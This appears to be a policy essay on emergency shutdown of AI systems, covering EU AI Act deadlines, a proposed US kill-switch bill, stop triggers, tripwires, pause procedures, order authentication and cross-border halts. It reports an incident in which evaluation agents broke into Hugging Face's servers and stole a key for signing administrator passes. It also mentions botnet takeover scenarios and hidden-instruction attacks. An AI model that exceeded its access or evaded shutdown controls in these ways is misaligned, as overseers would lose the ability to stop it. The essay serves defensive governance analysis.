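Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers 2 days to report a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay. The national authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days of receiving the report. If an incident has the 15-day limit and both use all their time, the authority may not act until 22 days after the provider learned of the incident.

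Even these limits may have little effect for now. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear what Article 73 can apply to before then. The delay also covers the required stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend a dangerous system.

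Developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have similar deadlines. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This schedule suits an authority that wants to understand an accident and warn other companies, but it is far too slow for interrupting an accident in progress.

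The Hugging Face case shows how slow the Kill Switch Act's reporting deadline is. If the Act had been in force and had covered OpenAI's internal evaluations, and if the alert of 27 June had counted as awareness of an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not set a deadline in hours for obeying an emergency order. A company would have to confirm the stop "as soon as practicable". The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company could have a month to repair a broken shutdown switch without penalty.

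A fast stop can conflict with the investigation that follows. During its own investigation, Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. This rule should not prevent an emergency stop, but it is a reason to copy the logs before rebuilding anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its damaged service in early July, it erased the agents' messages.

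### What can trigger a stop

AI has no equivalent of the share index that triggers a market-wide trading halt. The closest thing to an agreed measure is the amount of computing used to train a model, and Barnett and colleagues gave compute thresholds their top grade for technical readiness. But that amount doesn't change after training ends, so a regulator can use it to choose which models to watch but not to detect when one of them has started to do harm.

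A measure of dangerous abilities would be more relevant but harder to use. Barnett and colleagues gave capability thresholds their middle grade, which means the thresholds still need significant work. Tests can also be inconclusive, as when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

Narrower measurements can trigger a stop automatically. A retailer can cap its agent's spending, and a cloud company can cut off a server that suddenly contacts thousands of others. Barnett and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers on systems that AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. This partly makes up for the lack of an AI index, because a power company already measures the state of its grid and can respond to a dangerous change without knowing whether AI caused it. But none of these measurements would detect stolen data.

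An observed event can also serve as an automatic trigger if software can recognise it without judging anyone's intentions. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, which can include planting a fake password that no legitimate job would use. Any agent that tries the password has gone somewhere it should not be. The events listed in the Kill Switch Act are much harder for software to recognise, because somebody would have to work out whether an AI system caused ten deaths, or whether its developer intended the goal it was pursuing.

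Officials can make that kind of judgement and respond to dangers that nobody thought to put in a rule, but they need time to collect evidence and consult one another. Perez argues that courts and agencies struggle most with small harms that someone must stop before they add up, and with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for officials to build a record.

A permission that expires can stop a system even if nobody sends an order. Chip licences would work this way, and so could the passes that agents use to reach their tools. If each pass lasts ten minutes and the company stops renewing them, the agents all lose access within ten minutes. If renewal also requires a clean report from a monitor, a broken monitor stops the agents too.

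This protection fails if the agents can renew their own passes. In July OpenAI's agents obtained the key that a shared service used to sign administrator passes, and could then make new ones at any time. A company that relies on expiry has to keep the signing key on a system the agents cannot reach.

### Throttle, restrict, suspend, shut down

A weaker trigger can justify a milder response. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, developed this idea for AI, drawing on how companies respond to cyberattacks. It described a range of measures a developer could take if a model already in use turned out to be dangerous. The developer could restrict particular users, limit how often people used the model, block some of its abilities or uses, or shut it down. The paper recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and make sure in advance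 that customers accept such measures.

The Kill Switch Act adopts both the phrase and the approach. Its graduated framework starts with throttling, which means slowing a model's output, limiting access to it or giving it less computing power. A company could then disable a particular ability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

The press release for the bill, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes throttling as an ability developers would be required to have. But the bill itself only requires the Secretary to consider making the graduated framework compulsory, and throttling is not among the four abilities that every covered company must have. This is unfortunate because the framework would apply once there was evidence of a credible risk, while the Secretary could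 not give an emergency order until an incident had occurred.

Throttling is most valuable when harm is growing exponentially. In the doubling version of Knight's losses, suppose someone had slowed the router after five minutes so that the rate of loss doubled every ten minutes instead of every five. The loss after 45 minutes would have been about $55 million instead of $460 million, and staff would still have had 40 minutes to find the fault.

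Throttling does little when a single action can cause the harm. A slowed agent can still delete a database, so removing its access to the database would be better. Developers should choose a measure based on how the system does harm, and should be able to skip milder ones when the danger is already severe.

### False alarms and interrupted services

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions, about 1,000 of its roughly 1,009 daily alarms will be false.

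If each alarm pauses one session for ten minutes, the agents lose about 168 hours of work a day in total, which is tolerable across a million sessions. The pauses are worthwhile if a pause that catches a dangerous session prevents, on average, at least 112 times as much harm as a single pause causes. If each alarm instead paused the whole model for ten minutes, the model would almost never run. Automatic stops therefore have to be narrow unless the trigger is extremely reliable.

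A stop can also cause physical harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders, and that shutting down a chemical plant too abruptly can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Stopping an AI system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients can similarly harm them if staff no longer have a manual procedure ready.

The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown. Moving customers to an earlier version would often reduce that risk, if that version does not have the same fault. Customers that cannot tolerate an interruption could register in advance, and the developer could shut off their service last or give them a few minutes to switch over. But a general exemption for hospitals or power companies would be dangerous, because an agent causing harm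 might be running inside one of them.

### Proving that an order is genuine

A forged stop order can shut down a competitor's service or a hospital's software, and a forged restart order can undo a real stop. The Kill Switch Act includes no procedure for authenticating either kind of order.

OpenAI's agents accepted orders from one another without proof of authority. OpenAI reported that during the attack, one agent posted a message asking the others to hold while it prepared the next step, and others waited for its permission to continue. A stop order sent to the model as a message has the same weakness, because the model may obey an impostor or ignore the real operator. Sending the order to the conventional software that controls the agent's tools is safer, because that software can check the order before acting.

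A digital signature, like the one on a chip licence, would provide most of that check by showing that the holder of the secret key signed the order and that nobody has changed it since. The order should name the system and the scope of the stop. It also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or an attacker could resend a genuine order months later.

A signature proves only that someone used the right key, which may have been stolen. For a broad shutdown, the recipient could also call the sender back on a number agreed in advance, or require signatures from two officials. These checks should take minutes if both sides have practised them, but otherwise the recipient may spend the first hour finding out whom to call.

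The amount of checking should depend on how much damage a false order could do. One signature could be enough to pause a single agent for ten minutes, but closing a data centre or restarting a dangerous model should require more. A recipient checking a doubtful order could meanwhile prevent the system from starting new tasks, which would limit the harm if the order turned out to be real.

### Pausing first and reviewing afterwards

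False alarms, dependent services and forged orders are all reasons to prefer short automatic pauses to automatic shutdowns. In 2010, a five-second pause in the futures market gave traders time to reconsider without closing the market. Software could similarly pause an agent that hits a tripwire, save its work, and leave a person to decide whether to resume it, restrict it or shut it down. The pause would stop any real harm before a person could respond to the alert, and a false alarm would delay the agent's work by only a few minutes.

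Human attention is the limiting resource. If each of the 1,009 daily alarms takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start approving restarts out of habit. The staff who handled OpenAI's alert on 27 June traced the activity correctly but still let the evaluation continue, so reviewers need clear rules on which actions should prevent an agent from resuming.

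The company must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the alarm in time. An agent that has broken into another company's servers should stay paused, unlike a stock exchange, which reopens automatically after a short halt. According to Axios, OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerted did not respond quickly, and eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully autonomous. Stopping by default suits research, where a mistaken stop mostly wastes time and money. For a service that a hospital depends on, it may be safer to resume with fewer tools or an older model.

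An attacker could keep a rival's agent paused by repeatedly setting off the same alarm. The company could limit this by sending repeated alarms with the same cause to a person, who could block the attacker.

Governments are badly placed to run these pauses themselves, because the developer holds the evidence and the controls. But they could require companies to have pause procedures, and could set a maximum time for each of the five steps. The Kill Switch Act would probably allow this without amendment, since the Secretary would write the detailed rules on shutdown capability and update them every year. Inspectors could then plant a harmless test agent in a company's systems and time how long the company takes to find it, stop it and prove that every copy is off.

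## Why no layer can halt AI across borders

A government can set time limits for stopping an agent, but only for companies within its jurisdiction. An agent that starts on a server in Virginia could break into a company's network in Seoul within minutes and leave a program running on a machine in São Paulo. American, Korean and Brazilian officials might each be able to order a stop in their own country, but no international body could order a stop in all three.

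The United Nations Security Council comes closest to having the authority to halt AI across borders. It can give binding orders to every member state if it finds a threat to international peace, and nothing in the UN Charter prevents it from finding that AI poses one. But the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto such an order. The Council also has no inspectors and no procedure for halting a computer system.

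### Trading halts end at the border

Finance has the same gap. On 9 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within minutes of the opening, and trading stopped across the United States for 15 minutes. London and Frankfurt kept trading. Toronto stopped, but under Canada's own rules, which halt its share markets whenever the American halt takes effect and rely on a Canadian index when the American markets are closed.

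The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are the world's market regulators, cannot halt trading. Its non-binding 2018 recommendations on extreme volatility encourage exchanges that trade the same or related products to communicate when one of them pauses trading.

The European Union has no market-wide halt either, but its members have closer arrangements for single shares. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a major exchange that halts a share must notify its national regulator, so that regulators can decide whether other exchanges should halt it too. If a regulator suspends a share over suspected market abuse, for example, it informs its counterparts in other member states, who must also suspend the share unless this would seriously harm investors or the market. A regulator that declines must explain why.

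The EU's markets authority, ESMA, can ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) across member states if national regulators have not dealt adequately with a threat that crosses borders. A ban lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. Britain challenged this power in the EU's highest court and lost in 2014. ESMA has the power because EU members, unlike the United States and China, have agreed to obey common laws and a common court.

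### How an American order reaches other countries

American law partly makes up for the lack of an international authority that can stop AI. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because of an order from one US government department, and customers worldwide lost access. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, explains this reach by distinguishing two American powers: the "long arm", which can force an American company to hand over data it holds abroad, and the "kill switch", which can force it to cut off a foreign customer.

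The kill switch relies on two bodies of law. Under sanctions law, the Treasury can order American companies to stop doing business with a named person or organisation. Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of American technology based on destination, use or type of user, including nationality. Either way, the order binds the American supplier, so the foreign customer loses the service even if it has broken no law of its own country.

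After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. The company later corrected this statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

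This power is a fast substitute for an international layer and needs no treaty. But the United States decides for everyone, without a vote by other governments, and the Khan case had nothing to do with a dangerous computer system.

The power also depends on an American company controlling something the target needs. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France train their own models and publish the weights of many of them. The US government could order American cloud providers to stop offering a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek could keep running it in China, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it too. Denying DeepSeek new chips would make its next model harder to train but would not stop the current one.

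The US government can sometimes pressure a foreign company by threatening its access to the American financial system. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed cutting off the Swiss bank MBaer. According to Chavez, the bank, which was appealing against the loss of its Swiss licence, dropped the appeal the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. An AI developer with mostly domestic customers and its own government's support would have much less to fear from such a threat.

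Even two governments that agreed to stop an AI might fail once its weights had been copied. Barnett and colleagues consider a system that has spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of machines that someone has secretly taken over. They are unsure whether anyone could shut it down, and the measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the power grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a lasting botnet (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

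### Sovereign clouds and trusted access

Many of America's allies worry more about losing access to AI than about failing to stop it. Two days after the June order, the head of an Indian start-up alliance called for countries to train, host and govern their own models. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, argued that without such models any country was "one Friday-evening directive away from disruption". The same month Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, presented a package of laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. It would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how well they resist foreign interference, and public bodies would have to use the higher levels for their most sensitive work.

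American companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which give Europeans more control over the service. Residents of the EU operate Amazon's version. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them, and has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Google offers a version with no connection to outside networks. Chavez concludes that these measures could not prevent an American cut-off, but would delay it, make it more visible and help the European partners contest it.

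The same features would also slow a justified stop. Suppose a European health ministry runs an American model in an isolated cloud, and the developer discovers that strangers can take control of the model by hiding instructions in ordinary documents. The developer can withdraw the model from its own servers within hours, but the ministry's copy keeps running until someone in Europe switches it off. If the warning arrives during a trade dispute, officials may suspect that the US government is behind it.

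A sovereign cloud therefore needs a local authority that can stop the model. In this example, a national regulator could act under the EU AI Act once the Act's rules for the system apply. A local copy would help because European experts could use it to check the developer's warning themselves.

Chavez wants the law to limit Washington's power to cut off a trusted partner's access to AI. Washington could do so only for specified reasons, such as a serious security breach or theft of model weights, and would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem. Essential services such as health care would keep their AI even during a full cut-off. That exemption makes sense in a dispute between governments, but it would be dangerous if the model itself were faulty.

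After the June withdrawal, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. Such a channel would help when the concern is who uses a model. It would not help if the model behaves dangerously on its own, because a trusted hospital would be running the same model as everyone else.

### What companies and governments have agreed so far

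In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set a limit on the risk it would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. But each company chose its own limit, and nobody else could enforce it.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on slowing AI. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow development but did not ask them to do so yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when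 developers build AI above a chosen level of capability, which differs from halting a system that is already running.

Amodei followed with a three-step plan on 12 September. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Perez says the plan includes coordinated capability checkpoints, and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Only the first step has begun, with outside evaluators now working at Anthropic.

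The later steps face opposition in both capitals. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that President Trump showed no interest and that some people think antitrust law could be used to block an agreement between American companies. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's calls as "fearmongering". Some Chinese scholars already distrusted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University (2026) noted in June that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before an earlier appeal for a slowdown. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

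The United States and China agreed to more modest measures when Xi Jinping visited the United States later in September. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcements did not define an incident or require the country that receives a warning to act on it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

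The channel could still save time. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to trace the July attack, although both do business in the United States and OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, or Chinese agents into an American one, the victim might not know whom to ask. With the channel, one government could send the other a server's address and ask who was running it.

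Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

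| Arrangement | Does it inform, slow or stop? |
| --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Could slow or prevent a new model, if the company keeps its promise |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | None of these yet; it asks for the means to slow development |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Informs, through evaluators; would slow development if other companies and governments joined |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Informs |
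| US–China dialogue and November talks, 2026 | Inform |

### Three possible designs

To coordinate a halt, governments at least have to know where the chips are, be able to check what those chips are doing, and keep model weights from spreading. Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between restrictions on training, inference and post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model. If a dangerous model already exists, the halt has to cover inference, because a limit on new training runs will not stop that model.

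The table compares three ways to organise a halt after agents built on one developer's model start attacking power companies from servers in several countries.

| Step | International body | National laws with matching triggers | Notice and mutual recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Countries sign a treaty that gives the body inspectors and a voting rule | Each country passes a law with the same thresholds and tests | Each country names an office that answers at any hour, and all agree on what a notice must contain |
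| Warning | A member or an inspector reports the attacks | A regulator finds that the model has crossed a threshold | One country stops the model at home and sends the others its evidence |
| Decision | Members vote | The law requires a halt, so nobody votes | Each recipient pauses the model for three days while it checks the evidence |
| Halt | The body orders governments to act, and they order their companies | Each government orders its own companies | Each government extends, narrows or lifts its pause |
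| Confirmation | The body's inspectors visit data centres | National regulators check, and other countries review their work | Each government reports what it has stopped and explains any refusal |

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei, proposes that an international body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It suggests that the UN General Assembly start with a process on verification. Such a body would have more power than most of its predecessors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can inspect nuclear sites and report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot shut down a reactor.

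Countries could coordinate through matching triggers, without a powerful new organisation. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that countries agree in advance on warning signs that would slow or pause specified work, including rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman used to chair a risk group, offers a partial model. It sets standards against money laundering, and its members, who include the United States and China, write them into their own laws. Members inspect one another, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short.

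But the countries would have to decide whose work stops when a model crosses the line. If only that model's developer has to pause, the most advanced company stops first and its rivals catch up. If every developer has to pause, companies that are behind have to stop because of a danger they did not create. Alaga and Schuett proposed a version of the second rule for companies in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until the necessary precautions were in place.

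Notice and mutual recognition would resemble the EU's rule on suspended shares, under which a regulator must follow another's suspension or explain why not. Canada's trading halt is stricter because it takes effect without any review of the American decision. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, suggests that allies could build up to this in AI by first accepting one another's security evaluations, then agreeing on common tests, and only much later aligning their export controls. He also wants a new American agency to be able to check an urgent claim within 72 hours, which would fit a three-day pause.

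### The Conficker worm

Mutual recognition would depend on voluntary cooperation, which has worked across borders before. In November 2008 the Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers, eventually infecting millions. Each day, every infected machine used the date to generate a list of 250 internet addresses, which it checked for new instructions. Whoever wrote the worm could take command of all the machines by registering just one of those addresses.

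Security researchers worked out the calculation, so they could predict the addresses and register them first. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members included security companies, ICANN (the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system) and several of the registries that control endings such as .com, including China's national registry.

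The worm's author responded with a version that, starting on 1 April, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day. These addresses used more than a hundred domain endings, most of them national. The group had a few weeks to persuade registries around the world to block the addresses, and it could not compel any of them. Most registries cooperated, and the group largely kept the author from using the addresses.

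It did not eliminate the worm. The new version also let infected machines pass instructions directly to one another, and in April some received an update that way. Millions of computers were still infected more than a year later, because the group could block addresses but could not clean other people's machines.

This was an easier case for cooperation than most AI halts would be. The registries gained nothing from the worm and gave up little by blocking addresses that nobody else wanted. They could also check the group's request by running the same calculation themselves. Governments would have similar reasons to cooperate against agents attacking everyone, but far fewer if the halt covered a profitable model or a training run they hoped would put their own country ahead.

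### A country that refuses

None of the designs could force a powerful country to halt a system it wanted to keep. The country could refuse to sign the treaty, decline to pass the matching law or ignore the notice. Other countries could impose sanctions or withhold chips, but both work slowly. Barnett and colleagues also examine *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI. Sabotage might stop a system that orders could not, but it could also start a war.

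A refusal to take part does less damage to an emergency halt than to an agreement on pacing. Leicht and Singer warn that under a pacing agreement, the world faces nearly as much risk as before if even one major developer keeps going. In an attack by agents, each country that joins the halt removes some of the servers, accounts and network connections the agents use. Notice and mutual recognition would let willing countries act immediately, while an international body might still be waiting for a vote.

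### Fear of falling behind

A country that intends to comply may still fear that its rivals are cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem among companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would benefit from restraint but each does better by breaking the agreement. For governments, Wagman proposes making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest.

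A short formula shows how much detection that takes. Suppose a country gains *g* by secretly carrying on, loses *c* if others catch it, and keeps none of the gain in that case. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *c*, or *p* < *g* / (*g* + *c*)

For a year-long pause in training, the gain from a secret lead might be three times the penalty for cheating. Other countries would then need at least a 75 per cent chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. For a three-day halt on one faulty system, the penalty might be ten times the gain, and a 9 per cent chance would be enough. These ratios are invented, but if the real ones are similar, countries should find it much easier to agree on brief emergency halts than on pacing.

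Negotiations have mostly concerned the pace of AI development, which is harder to agree on than stopping AI agents during an attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Beijing could reasonably see that as a request to slow down while it is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A promise to stop agents that are attacking foreign power companies would not affect who is ahead.

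### False alarms

An international vote would prevent many mistaken halts, but any that passed would apply everywhere. Matching triggers have a similar weakness, because if the agreed test is faulty, every country that uses it will make the same error.

Mutual recognition would produce more false alarms, because any member could start a halt. At the 2 per cent error rate assumed earlier for a single authority, ten countries acting independently would wrongly stop a harmless system 18.3 per cent of the time. The three-day limit would reduce the harm from these mistakes, though three days without an important service could still do a lot of damage. A recipient should therefore be able to exempt essential users while it checks the evidence, unless the danger comes from their systems.

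Some false alarms would be deliberate. A government could announce a danger in a foreign model to help a company at home, and cite secret intelligence as its evidence. The duty to pause should apply only if the notice contains something the recipient can test, such as the addresses of the attacking servers or a method of getting around the model's safeguards. Testing such a method takes skilled staff, however, and Rasser writes that most allied testing bodies lack the necessary access to models, computing power and security-cleared experts.

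### Verification

Inspectors can confirm that a known data centre has shut down. Barnett and colleagues gave their top grade for technical readiness to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, their middle grade to concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres, and their lowest to chips that report their own location. A government could therefore prove that its declared data centres are idle, but not that it has no undeclared ones.

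Closing the factories that make advanced chips would be easier to verify, since rivals could monitor the factories by satellite and through their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues think this could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted early enough. But closing the factories would only slow development, because the chips already in use would keep running.

These weaknesses affect the three designs differently. A treaty body and matching laws both depend on each member trusting that the others have stopped. Under a notice system, the country that reported the servers can check part of the result itself by seeing whether attacks from them stop. An end to the attacks would not prove that the other government had deleted the agents or their weights, but it is what the victim mainly needs during an emergency.

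Notice and mutual recognition is therefore the most practical design to try first, and the US–China channel could carry the notices. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. A first agreement could be much narrower. Each government would promise to acknowledge a warning within an hour, find out whether the attacking server was on its territory, and isolate it if so. Neither would have to slow its research or let foreign inspectors into its data centres.
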